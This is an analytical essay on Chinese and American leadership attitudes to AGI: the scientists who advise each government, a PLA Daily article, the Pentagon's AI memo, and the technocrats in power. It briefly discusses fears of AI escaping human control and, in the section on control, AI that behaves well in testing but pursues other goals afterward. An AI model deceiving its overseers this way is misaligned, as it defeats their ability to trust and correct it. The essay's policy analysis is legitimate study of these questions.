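Chinese leaders regularly attend lectures. Gao Wen gave the Politburo one on AI in 2018. The legislature's standing committee has its own lecture series, and Tan, a professor of computer vision, spoke to its members the same year about the development of AI and its effects on society (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*).

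Rank also gives some Chinese scientists access to officials. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering elect leading scientists as academicians, and officials consult them about major projects. Some scientists sit in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an assembly that advises the Party and the state but can't pass laws. Others run state laboratories and can argue for their own kind of research when they apply for funding.

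Officials, journalists and researchers also write internal reports (*neican*) that circulate only among officials of a certain rank. These probably contain the frankest advice, but outsiders almost never see them. Outsiders can read the published version in papers such as *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. Gao wrote about AI there in 2023, according to PKU News' *Gao Wen* (2023).

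Arcesati and Creemers write in *Chinese Assessments of AI* that experts close to the state usually structure their published advice in the same way. They describe a new technology, weigh its gains and risks, and then recommend how the authorities can steer it towards goals they already have. This format suits a scientist who wants to present AGI as a way to raise productivity, but it is awkward for one who thinks the state should stop pursuing AGI.

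### Gao Wen and the first breakthrough

In February 2025 the *People's Daily* gave Gao most of a page in a series on studying Xi's thought. By then he was an academician and director of Pengcheng Laboratory. The laboratory is a partner of the technology company Huawei and is on an American trade blacklist. In *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, Gao calls AI a strategic high ground in the competition between great powers.

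Gao's remark about the passage from weak to strong AI comes later, in the full Chinese text reposted by the website Laoyaoba. He goes on to say that, in the more distant future, strong AI will have disruptive effects everywhere, and that whoever breaks through first will control future development (谁率先实现突破，谁就掌握未来发展的主导权). Gao has briefed the Politburo, and his claim is very close to the first step of the American race argument. It is the clearest sign that at least one well-placed adviser sees something like AGI as a prize.

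But this is one sentence in a long article, most of which is about factories, hospitals, care for the elderly, a national computing network and the AI+ initiative. Gao wants AI to be "safe and controllable", but the dangers he lists are data security, algorithmic discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. He does not mention AI escaping human control.

Gao's choice of terms also bears on the dispute over translation. He says large models have already marked the start of general AI (通用人工智能) and will remain the main direction for developing it in the foreseeable future, but that "strong AI" (强人工智能) would decide who leads. He thus treats strong AI as a later stage than general AI, whereas the *People's Daily* treated the two as the same thing in 2023. Evidence that Chinese officials are thinking about AGI may therefore appear under either term.

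### The scientists who fear losing control

Several eminent Chinese scientists worry that machines could escape human control. *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (The Economist, 2024) has the best-known list of them. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, said in July 2024 that AI was a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, and Xue Lan, who chairs the state's expert committee on AI governance, also thought AI might threaten the human race. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, believed that AGI models would eventually see people as people see ants.

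These short second-hand summaries make the group look more uniform than it is. Zhang, an academician who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, is enthusiastic about nearly every use of AI. In a June 2024 paper, he calls it the engine of a fourth industrial revolution and looks forward to agents that plan their own tasks, write code and improve themselves, though he also makes five proposals on governance. In August 2025 he and a state planning official appeared in a People's Daily (2025) piece promoting AI+ as the successor to Internet+. Wanting today's AI in every hospital is consistent with fearing what AI may become in twenty years.

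In an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator that ran in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng argues that the current way of training AI on people's feedback will probably fail with a superintelligence, and that even small differences between its goals and human values could end in catastrophe. He would rather have AI develop empathy and moral intuition than obey rules from outside. He says safety should come before capability, and that it is "better to slow down a bit" than to risk something irreversible.

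This is a plain statement of the restraint hypothesis in a state newspaper. However, in the same interview Zeng defines AGI as a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has "broad application prospects". He wants to slow down superintelligence, so on these definitions a government could follow his advice and still pursue AGI, though in practice it might be hard to stop between the two. He also says that the countries with advanced AI bear the greater responsibility to prevent its reckless development, and he praises China's governance initiative. Beijing had little reason to object to any of this. *China Daily* is an English-language paper for foreigners, and it printed a note that the views were not necessarily its own.

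### Zhu Songchun and other routes to AGI

Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and sits in the political consultative conference, is more interested in winning by a different route. According to The Economist, he has compared AI development in importance to "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced China's long-range nuclear weapons. No prominent Chinese adviser has come closer to asking for a Manhattan Project, but the language of the Five-Year Plan suggests that the government did not agree to one.

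Zhu is critical of large language models. He told Yuan in an interview in *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025) that Americans had persuaded the world that general AI required huge datasets, computing power and chips, and that this had pushed up American companies' share prices and discouraged everyone else. A language model learns from a vast amount of data to do one small task, predicting the next word. Zhu wants the reverse, which he calls "small data, big tasks". His general AI would handle an unlimited range of tasks, identify what needs doing without being told, and act on values instead of reacting to data. His institute's Tong Test, modelled on developmental tests for infants, measures both abilities and values.

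CSET, the Georgetown centre that published this interview in English, translates Zhu's term as "general purpose AI". Its editor explains that Chinese writers usually use the term to mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition. That may be right in most cases, but it fits Zhu badly, since he says such a system must think and reason in a space equivalent to a human being's. Hannas and Chang, also of CSET, differ from the editor in holding that Chinese authors use the two terms interchangeably.

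Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, studied how Chinese scientists see the limits of large language models. They collected public statements by leading figures at the main AI institutes and checked them against published research. They searched a research database and the web, in Chinese and English, for papers from 2021 onwards, with mainly Chinese authors, that dealt with both language models and general AI. This produced 78 papers, of which the lead analyst discarded 15 as off topic. A specialist read the other 63 and highlighted 24 that addressed weaknesses keeping language models short of general AI, such as poor reasoning, false statements and difficulty in learning new tasks.

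They concluded that an influential part of China's AI community doubts that language models alone will lead to general AI, and that the state supports alternatives. Five of the scientists who had expressed doubts in public, including Zhu, Zeng and Zhang, also wrote papers in the sample, so they were apparently acting on those doubts in their research.

This method can find doubters but can't show how common they are. A search for papers that mention general AI will miss researchers who never use the term, and the 24 papers are chosen examples with no American sample for comparison. Several of them, such as a survey of false statements by language models and a paper on a more efficient way to fine-tune them, try to improve language models and could just as easily have come from an American laboratory. The statements also date from 2024 or earlier, and language models have become much better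 at reasoning since then, so what these scientists were telling people at the time may not reflect what they would say now.

The scientists also tend to recommend what they themselves build:

| Scientist | His own work | Route to general AI he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun | Simulated agents such as Tong Tong | Agents that learn from little data and have built-in values |
| Zeng Yi | A laboratory for brain-inspired AI | Systems that copy the brain's structure and evolution |
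| Huang Tiejun | Founded the Beijing Academy of AI, which invests in brain emulation | Language models combined with brain-inspired AI and robots |
| Tang Jie | Founded Zhipu, a language-model company | Large models that act in the physical world, with hints from biology |

They may still be right, but a Politburo member who heard all four would learn that general AI was worth having and that each speaker's field deserved more money. A natural response would be to spread funds over many routes, which is roughly what the state has done.

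Zhu's approach has had practical support. He recommends simulating whole societies to test ways of governing, and CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* reports that a Peking University consortium, Huawei and the Academy of Sciences' automation institute are deploying a "social simulator" in Wuhan. Hannas and colleagues suggest that the state may also like his work because an AI with the Party's values built in would be easier to control than a language model whose inner workings nobody understands. Zhu does say that AI must understand human values before it can be trusted in important parts of the economy, but the researchers are inferring that the Politburo prefers this kind of AI.

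### Does Xi listen to the worried camp?

The Economist's article of August 2024 made a stronger claim than that worried scientists exist. It described them as having "the Communist Party's ear" and being increasingly influential, and said Xi had given his clearest signal yet that he took their concerns seriously. If so, China's leadership might be willing to restrain AGI. The evidence varies a good deal in quality:

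- **A letter.** In June 2024 Xi wrote to Yao to praise his work on AI. A Chinese leader has every reason to praise the country's most decorated computer scientist, whatever he thinks of his fears. The letter also came a month before Yao's comparison with nuclear weapons, so it can't have been an endorsement of that remark.
- **The Third Plenum.** That July the Central Committee listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters, and called for the monitoring of AI safety. The company it keeps on this list suggests that the drafters had serious accidents in mind, and not just rude chatbots. But the Chinese word for "safety" (安全) also means "security", and the passage doesn't mention loss of control.
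- **A study guide.** A guide for Party officials, which Xi reportedly edited himself, tells them to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". It says that AI will determine the fate of all mankind and must always be controllable, and that regulation should come before the harm and not after it.
- **Study sessions and grants.** After scientists from several countries met in Beijing in March 2024, AI risks became a subject of study sessions for Party leaders, and a state funding body began to support research on alignment. These can't have been Politburo sessions devoted to AI, because there were none between 2018 and 2025.

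The study guide is the best of these, since it instructs officials and leans towards acting early. But Xi had already said in his governance initiative in October 2023 that AI must stay under human control. The guide repeated that position, so it could have been written even if Yao hadn't persuaded him in 2024. Yao may also not have been the only source of the worry. In July 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, met Xi in Beijing and warned him about catastrophic AI risks.

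The same article also gives much of the evidence against its thesis. Most of China's security officials saw falling behind America as the greater danger. The science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, wrote that development was China's greatest source of security. The industry ministry, however, told researchers to test models for threats to humans. The disagreements were serious enough that a national AI law due in 2024 disappeared from the government's agenda.

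In the same month the Carnegie Endowment made the claim more cautiously, writing that concern about safety had begun among China's elite technical experts and "now appears to be gaining some traction" in top policy circles, but that major questions remained about what exactly worried the leadership. This version has held up better, since Xi called the risks of AI "unprecedented" in April 2025 but gave much more space to applications and self-reliance. By then The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* stressed his interest in putting AI to productive use.

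Singer and Sheehan (2025) find in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong the leadership thinks China's technology and economy are. This explanation doesn't depend on which advisers have influence with Xi. On this account, the leadership is freer to listen to Yao when it is confident and listens to the planners when it is anxious.

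Some members of the elite have different objections. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes advisers who see AI as an answer to China's economic troubles, and sceptics who worry about jobs and think local governments are wasting resources on it. If China's leaders slowed spending on AI for those reasons, they would look restrained to observers abroad even if they had not thought about AGI.

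Xi has heard the worried scientists and uses some of their vocabulary. The Economist said in 2024 that if China restricted the most advanced research, it would be going further than any other big country. More than two years later, Beijing has not publicly offered to limit its own development of AI, which is evidence against the idea that the scientists have persuaded him.

### AGI in the *PLA Daily*

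Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he couldn't see into China's defence sector. One of the few public views of it is Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published on 21 January 2025 in the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Rong and Hu both work at the National Defence University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng was a major general and designed the army's first large computer war-gaming system. Xi signed the order for one of his decorations.

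The Chinese term for general AI appears once, in an editor's note that describes AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. Elsewhere, including in the title, the article uses the English letters "AGI". Its English translator takes this as a sign that it means AGI in the strong sense and not a general-purpose tool. The editor's note supports that reading, but the article also calls large language models "a representative form of AGI" and cites existing work on intelligence analysis and logistics as proof of AGI's importance. It seems to treat ChatGPT as an early step towards AGI.

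They write that many people wrongly see large models as only "enabling" technologies (赋能), which make existing weapons work better but don't bring about a military revolution. Chinese planners use the same word for what AI is supposed to do for the economy, so this criticism goes against the usual official way of talking about AI. They think AGI is "entirely different". It would react faster and know more than any person, give swarms of autonomous weapons an advantage in attack, and, most importantly, speed up science and technology as a whole. They conclude that the armed forces must treat it as a priority.

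Most of the article is about what could go wrong. AGI should reduce miscalculation, which causes many wars, but it might also make commanders overconfident. If AGI favours the attacker, striking first may be the best defence, which gives each side more reason to fear the other. AGI would also be easier to acquire and use than nuclear weapons, and countries that lag behind might use immature systems in battle.

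If commanders don't give AGI the authority to fire, they lose much of its deterrent effect, but giving it that authority puts human lives in the hands of a machine that has no stake in them. Rong and Hu cite an American war-gaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who says he has never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. They write that whether people could control AGI is a question "worthy of deep reflection", and they insist that AI must stay under human oversight and be "aligned" with human values.

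Rong and Hu conclude that the army should embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, and should first learn to cooperate with it and guard against an adversary using it in a surprise attack. This is how a race could begin in China, with officers who would prefer to be careful but fear what the Americans might do. Two months earlier, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Rong and Hu don't mention this, but readers at the National Defence University would almost certainly have known about it.

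The article shows that at least two senior military academics took AGI seriously in early 2025, and that the army's newspaper was willing to print their thoughts about losing control of it. It doesn't report a programme, a budget or an order. It appeared on page 7, in a column on AI and warfare that had carried more than 70 pieces by April 2023, and it raises many questions that it doesn't answer.

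The translator found no follow-up. Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models, buying equipment and connecting AI to command systems. Most of the PLA probably had more immediate uses for AI. The subject may instead have moved into classified discussions, but officers who wanted to make AGI a priority would also have needed to persuade thousands of colleagues, and that would probably have produced more articles, conferences or textbooks.

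### The Pentagon's strategy

The Pentagon's current AI strategy doesn't mention AGI either. It is a memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the head of what the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026), and its aim is to make the American armed forces "AI-first". Its seven leading projects include swarms of weapons, agents that help plan campaigns and choose targets, faster simulation, and AI models for all three million military and civilian staff. A classified annex covers special initiatives, so the public text may not be the whole strategy.

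The memo calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" in which "speed wins", and refers to an "AI arms race". It ranks the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define alignment, which could mean how AI behaves or agreement between offices, but speed comes first in either case. A monthly board can waive any internal rule that Congress hasn't written into law. Contracts must allow "any lawful use" of a model, whatever the company's own policies.

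The Pentagon memo is an order, while Rong and Hu were writing an essay and had no forces to direct, so they were freer to be philosophical. The contrast between the two texts is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officers worry about control and American ones don't, especially since the Pentagon employs plenty of people who write thoughtful articles about autonomous weapons. A fairer comparison is between the memo and the PLA's recent work on procurement and command systems, where both armed forces look much more interested in using available AI than in AGI.

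The American document still shows what the department will reward. Programme managers must report how fast they deploy AI, and offices whose exercises don't use it may lose funding. Meanwhile, the office meant to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

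One instruction also makes a Pentagon AGI programme almost unnecessary, because it requires suppliers to be able to deliver their latest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. If an American company builds AGI and sells it, the Pentagon expects to have it within a month, even if it never made AGI a goal.

Some members of Congress want the Pentagon to think about AGI explicitly. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study what AGI would mean for national security. The initiative would prepare the Pentagon for AGI, whoever builds it, but would not build it. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed its AI office in November but did not change the office's mission.

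### Who advises American leaders

The heads of American AI companies have the most direct access to the president. They meet him, sign accords with him and supply his armed forces. The heads of Chinese AI companies matter too, but the people who lecture Chinese leaders on AI are mostly academics and directors of state institutes. Both groups have interests to protect, since American executives want contracts and light regulation, and Chinese institute directors want grants for their own line of research.

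September 2026 was a good test of how much influence AI executives gain from their access to the administration. Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk supported him. Eleven days later Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Stanley added that up to two million people a week were using the department's AI platform, compared with perhaps 80,000 AI users before the platform was introduced. Trump sided with those who wanted to move fast. These executives had often got what they wanted when they asked the administration for fewer rules, so they seem to influence it mainly when it already agrees with them.

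Inside the White House, technology advisers such as Sacks and Krishnan disagreed with AI companies and doubted that AGI was imminent. Vance sounded more alarmed in May 2025, when he called AI an "arms race" and said that if America paused, it might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". The Economist found that Chinese security officials similarly feared falling behind America more than they feared AI.

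Scientists who don't run companies have to rely mostly on Congress and the press for influence. Hinton has briefed members of Congress on the danger of losing control of AI, and his warnings have reached an unusual range of people, including readers of the *PLA Daily*. Hannas and colleagues also quote him as saying that there is "a race, clearly, between China and the U.S." and that neither will slow down. American politicians can therefore cite him to argue either for restraint or that restraint is hopeless. He has allies in Congress, such as Sanders, but presidents don't have to act on congressional briefings.

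### Access and influence

A Chinese scientist's influence is harder to judge because outsiders can't see whether Xi accepts or ignores advice, but they can sometimes trace a phrase from a scientist to a policy document. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and former vice-minister of science, said that China must "explore the development of GAI in multiple ways" (多路径地探索通用人工智能发展). He named embodied and group intelligence as two of these ways. Two years later the Five-Year Plan's clause on general AI used very similar words, directly after a mention of the same two fields.

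The national plan seems to have adopted a scientist's agenda, which strengthens the case that its drafters meant a research goal beyond today's models. But Beijing's city government had used similar words in 2023, before Wu did. He may have shaped the plan, or he and the drafters may both have been repeating wording that was already safe to use.

Political safety affects everything Chinese advisers publish. Editors check their work against the Party's line, which the writers usually know in advance. An American scientist can go on television and call the president reckless, but Zeng can't say that Xi is moving too fast. So the lack of such criticism doesn't show that Chinese scientists approve of the pace.

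Between January 2025 and February 2026, Chinese editors published Gao on the rewards of breaking through first, Zhu on abandoning the American route, Rong and Hu on surprise attack, and Zeng on slowing down. Party newspapers don't usually print such different answers once the Party has settled a question. The simpler explanation is that the leadership had not yet made up its mind about AGI, though it may have decided secretly and let the debate continue as cover.

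## Engineers and politicians in the two leaderships

China's leaders are often engineers and American politicians are often lawyers, and some observers expect this to affect how each country treats AGI. Engineers might understand the technology better, or they might simply be more eager to build large projects. The backgrounds do differ, though how much depends on who counts as an engineer. It is much harder to show that this difference affects how each country treats AGI.

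### Counting the engineers

MacroPolo's *The Return of The Technocrats in Chinese Politics* (2022) defines technocrats as people who have both trained and worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Eight of the 24 Politburo members chosen at the October 2022 Party congress meet this definition, twice as many as in the previous Politburo, according to MacroPolo's *Nanometers over GDP* (2023). So do 69 of the 205 full members of the Central Committee.

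Other definitions give different counts. *China's new scientists* (Yu 2023) counts five prominent scientists among the Politburo's newcomers: an environmental engineer, a nuclear scientist, two men who ran space programmes, and Zhang Guoqing, now a vice-premier. Zhang is a scientist only in a loose sense, since he took a degree in electrical engineering and by 1987 was managing Middle East projects for a state arms company. Asia Society's *Aerospace Engineers to Communist Party Leaders* also counts five, but requires a background in the arms and aerospace industries, so its five presumably include someone else in place of the environmental engineer.

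The choice of definition matters most for the seven-member Standing Committee. MacroPolo counts only one technocrat on it, Ding Xuexiang, but counting by first degree would add Xi and Premier Li Qiang, making three. Xi studied chemical engineering at Tsinghua University but went straight into political work, so he isn't a technocrat by MacroPolo's definition. Li has a degree in agricultural machinery.

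The strictest test is membership of one of China's two national academies. A study by Li Cheng and Zhao Xiuye of the University of Hong Kong, reported in The Star's *Why leading Chinese scientists are rising to the top* (2026), found 30 academicians among the full and alternate members of the Central Committee in 2022, up from 15 a decade earlier. None of the 30 was in the Politburo.

The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) lists ten engineers, two physicists, two chemists and a geologist, based on the occupations that members declare. The U.S. House of Representatives Library's *Engineers in the United States House of Representatives* (2025) counts anyone with an engineering degree, which gives 21 in the House alone. The published biographies of the 15 cabinet department heads Trump appointed in early 2025 show one trained engineer, Energy Secretary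 Chris Wright, and six people with law degrees.

| Body | Technical members | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo, 2022 | 8 of 24 | Trained and worked in a technical field |
| Central Committee, full members, 2022 | 69 of 205 | Trained and worked in a technical field |
| Central Committee, full and alternate members, 2022 | 30 of 376 | Elected to a national academy |
| Congress, 2025 | 15 of 541 | Declared occupation of engineer, physicist, chemist or geologist |
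| House of Representatives, 2025 | 21 of 435 | Engineering degree |
| Heads of US departments, early 2025 | 1 of 15 | Engineering degree |

These definitions differ, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap between a third of the Central Committee's full members and a few per cent of Congress. Congress would still be far behind if its 20 physicians were counted. Law degrees are about as common in Congress (187 of 541, or 35%) as technocrats are among the Central Committee's full members (34%).

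China's technocrats were once far more dominant than they are now. The website China-US Focus gives 18 of 24 Politburo members in 2002, 13 of 25 in 2007 and only four in 2012. The State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017, when the Politburo had about as few technocrats as at any time this century. If engineers in the Politburo were what made China ambitious about AI, the plan should have come fifteen years earlier or five years later. (AI itself was improving quickly in 2017, which is probably the better explanation.)

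### Purges and the next congress

The 2022 figures are out of date. Ma Xingrui, one of Yu's five scientists, had commanded a mission to the Moon. The Straits Times' *China purges third Politburo member in deepening anti-graft drive* reports that the authorities put him under investigation in April 2026 and that the Party expelled him in July for taking money and property and arranging jobs for people. Semafor's *Xi steps up corruption purge* connects his fall with Beijing's scrutiny of state aerospace and defence companies. Xi has directed a great deal of money into technology, and corruption in the sector has followed.

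In October 2026 the Central Committee confirmed a record 33 expulsions. Only 279 of the 376 people named to the committee in 2022 attended the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences*. One of the 33 was Jin Zhuanglong, who ran the industry ministry when it made general AI a focus of its 2023 funding round. The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* also names former heads of state aerospace, shipbuilding and nuclear companies. That list comes from *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper hostile to the Party, so it deserves some caution.

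This was not a purge of engineers. Sixteen of the 33 came from the armed forces, according to Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri*, which relays the BBC. The Politburo has lost three members since 2022, two of them generals, and gained another general. If Ma was among MacroPolo's eight technocrats, as seems almost certain, seven of the 22 members are now technocrats, nearly the same share as before.

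The next Party congress is due in the second half of 2027, when analysts expect Xi to take another five-year term. MacroPolo expected technocrats who delivered results to be promoted by then, and Yu thinks some of the scientists could eventually be candidates for the top leadership. For AGI, it will matter more whether anyone who has worked on AI is promoted. None of Yu's five has worked on it. The officials with the closest backgrounds rank lower. The education minister, Huai Jinpeng, is a computer scientist, and one of his vice-ministers, Chen Jie, is an AI specialist.

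### From an engineering degree to a policy on AGI

For the backgrounds to matter, three things have to be true:

1. Technical training helps a leader understand AGI.
2. Leaders who understand AGI judge it differently from those who don't.
3. Their judgement decides what the state does.

MacroPolo, Yu, and Li and Zhao describe who the technocrats are and why the Party promotes them. None of them tests whether a leader's training changes a country's AI policy, so the argument below relies on scattered cases.

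Training in one technical field gives little understanding of another. An aerospace engineer knows how small faults combine into disasters, and would probably ask better questions about testing than a former provincial propaganda chief. But engineers design a rocket part by part and can usually trace a failure to a component, while nobody designs the inner workings of a large language model that way. Someone who has spent a career with machines that work as designed might even be too confident that people could control a more capable AI.

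Even if the leaders do understand AGI, it isn't obvious whether that would make them more or less eager to develop it. Gao Wen and Andrew Yao both know far more about AI than anyone in the Politburo, but Gao sees AGI as a prize and Yao sees it as a threat to humanity. MacroPolo asserts, but doesn't show, that technocrats are less political than other officials, more interested in solving problems, and more inclined to believe in technological progress. If that is right, they should lean towards ambition, though people who believe in progress can also be the first to notice that a particular machine is dangerous.

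The American examples show no clear link between technical training and attitudes to AI either. Jay Obernolte, a Republican on the House Library's list, has a master's degree in AI and supported the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating it. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who proposed federal checks on advanced systems, are both lawyers. Sriram Krishnan, who trained as an engineer, dismissed the idea that AGI is imminent.

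Jimmy Carter, who had trained for the navy's nuclear submarines, stopped commercial reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel in 1977 because it produces plutonium that could be used in bombs. His engineering background may not explain the decision, since Gerald Ford, a lawyer, had called for a halt the year before.

The last link, from judgement to policy, is strongest in the Central Science and Technology Commission. In 2023 it took over strategic planning from the science ministry, which now does the commission's administrative work (The Diplomat, 2023). According to the South China Morning Post, Ding is the most senior official ever to oversee technology, since his two predecessors were not on the Standing Committee. Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China’s New Central Science and Technology Commission*, says the Party wants to use the commission to rally scientists by appealing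 to their patriotism.

Ding Xuexiang, the only technocrat on the Standing Committee, runs the body that would most likely direct a national AGI project. This is the best available evidence for the technocracy argument. Ding spent 17 years at a materials research institute in Shanghai before his political career, but he was also Xi's aide for years and ran his office in Beijing. Xi may have chosen Ding for his knowledge of materials or because Xi trusts him.

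Below the top leadership, officials' incentives may matter more than their opinions. MacroPolo argues that provincial leaders used to be promoted for economic growth and are now promoted for "nanometers", meaning progress on finer computer chips and other technologies that China wants to make for itself. Three-quarters of the provincial technocrats who were full members of the previous Central Committee kept their seats at the 2022 Party congress, compared with a third of non-technocrats. Zhang Guoqing championed Siasun, a robot maker, as Party secretary of Liaoning province. Xi visited and praised the company shortly before the congress, and Zhang then joined the Politburo.

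An official in Zhang's position gains from promoting AI whatever he privately thinks of it, and has little reason to tell Xi that a favoured technology is advancing too fast. Yu points out that all five of her scientists rose through loyalty as well as skill, and Ma's expulsion shows that a distinguished scientific career gives no protection.

### An engineering state and a lawyerly society

The best-known version of the contrast comes from Dan Wang's book *Breakneck* (2025). Wang, a technology analyst who lived in China from 2017 to 2023, calls China an "engineering state" that tries to solve its problems by building, and the United States a "lawyerly society" that is very good at stopping things. In 2002 every member of the Standing Committee had trained as an engineer. From 1984 to 2020 every Democratic nominee for president or vice-president had attended law school. Wang admires China's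 railways and bridges but thinks its engineers treat the population as another building material. He gives the one-child policy and the Covid lockdowns as examples.

Critics object that lawyers also governed the United States when it was building railways, dams and motorways. Wang answers that American lawyers turned from making deals to suing and regulating in the 1960s, in reaction to the damage this building had done. That may well be true, but then the difference lies in institutions and incentives, and a law degree doesn't explain much. Others think the Party's organisation matters more than its leaders' degrees, because a government that can clear a valley of its residents without facing a court doesn't need engineers in charge to build. China's high-speed rail network grew from roughly 9,000 to 42,000 kilometres between 2012 and 2022, when the Politburo had few technocrats.

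Wang's contrast between China's engineering state and America's lawyerly society also fits AGI badly, because technical people, rather than lawyers, largely made the American decision to pursue it, in companies that needed no permit to train a model. Dario Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics, Elon Musk has a physics degree and Sam Altman studied computer science before dropping out. In China, technically trained founders such as DeepSeek's have the same ambition, but they have less freedom to pursue it than their American counterparts because the Party can stop them.

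Wang's account is more useful as a guide to how Beijing might act once it has made a decision. It suggests that the state would move fast and on a huge scale, and that few people would be able to object. An engineering state could mobilise to develop AGI or shut down a whole line of research, as its abrupt crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022 suggests. Wang's account doesn't show which is more likely.

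### The one-child policy

The one-child policy is the most discouraging precedent for rule by scientific advice. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh reconstructed its origins in *Just One Child* (2008). Song Jian was a missile scientist who specialised in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. At a conference in Helsinki in 1978, he learned that a Dutch mathematician had applied similar methods to population. Song and his colleagues then used them to model China's population, with the number of births per woman as the variable to adjust.

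Song's group calculated that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each. The arithmetic was reasonable. At that rate, each generation is about 1.4 times the size of the last, so four generations multiply a population of nearly a billion almost fourfold. The group also calculated an ideal population of 650 to 700 million. To get near that within a century, most couples would soon have to stop at one child.

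Births per woman had already fallen from almost six in 1970 to under three by the end of the decade, so Song had no good reason to project a constant rate for a century. His model also left out how families would respond, such as by aborting girls, and what officials would do to meet their quotas. Other Chinese experts proposed slower alternatives, including two children spaced well apart. But Song had computers and the prestige of the missile programme, which made his figures look more scientific than theirs.

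In September 1980 the Party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child. In 1983 alone, doctors sterilised more than 20 million people. The government relaxed the rules for many rural families in 1984 but didn't end the policy until the start of 2016, long after fertility had fallen below the level needed to replace the population.

The leaders who adopted the one-child policy weren't technical, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that technical leaders press on with drastic projects. Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun were revolutionaries with no scientific training, and Chen was already calling for a one-child limit in 1979, before Song had presented his figures to the wider field. Song seems to have given the leaders a scientific reason to do what some of them already wanted, but faster and more strictly. Leaders who knew more mathematics might have asked why he held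 the birth rate constant.

The later engineers also have a poor record on the policy, since the Standing Committee of 2002, which had nine engineers, kept it for its whole term. Li Peng, who trained in hydroelectric engineering, is a better example of an engineer-politician pressing on despite opposition. As premier, he pushed the Three Gorges Dam through the legislature in 1992, even though about a third of the delegates declined to vote for it.

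But lawyers do this too. Franklin Roosevelt and his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had both practised law, and they had the atomic bomb built on the word of physicists whose calculations they couldn't check. These cases all involved a small group of trusted experts, a threat that seemed to leave no time, and few people in a position to say no. An AGI programme could begin that way in either country. China could also ban AGI that way if Xi came to trust Yao as Deng's colleagues trusted Song.

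### Control, national pride and elections

The Party's wish to stay in control is probably better evidence of its attitude to AGI than its members' degrees are. An AGI that belonged to a private company would be a source of power outside the Party, and one that nobody could control would be worse. Xi has spent fourteen years removing people he considers unreliable. In January 2026 he warned against "two-faced" officials who profess loyalty while defying orders, according to Antena 3. AI safety researchers have a similar worry about systems that behave well in testing and pursue other goals afterwards, so Xi should find the idea easy to understand.

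The same fear could make Xi want AGI more. A ruler who can't trust his generals or ministers might be very interested in a machine that would carry out his orders without building a network of its own. The Party's need for control is therefore a reason for restraint only if Xi doubts that AGI would obey him.

Technological nationalism mostly favours pursuing AGI. Yu traces the promotion of scientists to "deep anxieties" about China's dependence on foreign parts, from semiconductors to aircraft engines. Qian Xuesen, who led China's missile programme after the United States deported him in 1955, later helped to groom Ma Xingrui and Yuan Jiajun, the two space engineers who joined the Politburo in 2022. Their personal link to that earlier struggle for self-reliance makes them likely to see American export controls as something to beat.

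But Chinese leaders who want self-reliance have more urgent priorities than AGI. A leadership that fears being cut off will put its money into the chips and engines that foreigners could withhold, and they can't withhold AGI because it doesn't exist yet. That would change if Beijing came to believe that an American company was about to build it. Nationalism would then be a strong reason to match the Americans, and a leader who had let China fall behind would find the failure hard to explain.

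Members of the US House face voters every two years, so most of them worry more about a fall in the stock market or the loss of local jobs than about what AI might do in 2035. Elections can also push politicians towards caution. Trump became more open to guardrails just after the midterms, even though understanding of AI had changed little that autumn.

American companies that want to build AGI can try to change who regulates them by funding political campaigns. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and supports candidates who oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want safeguards. Chinese companies can lobby ministries and flatter provincial leaders, but they can't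 pay to replace a member of the Politburo. In the US, the government's attitude to AGI depends partly on which companies spend the most and whether voters elect the candidates they back.

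## Laboratories, spending and computing power

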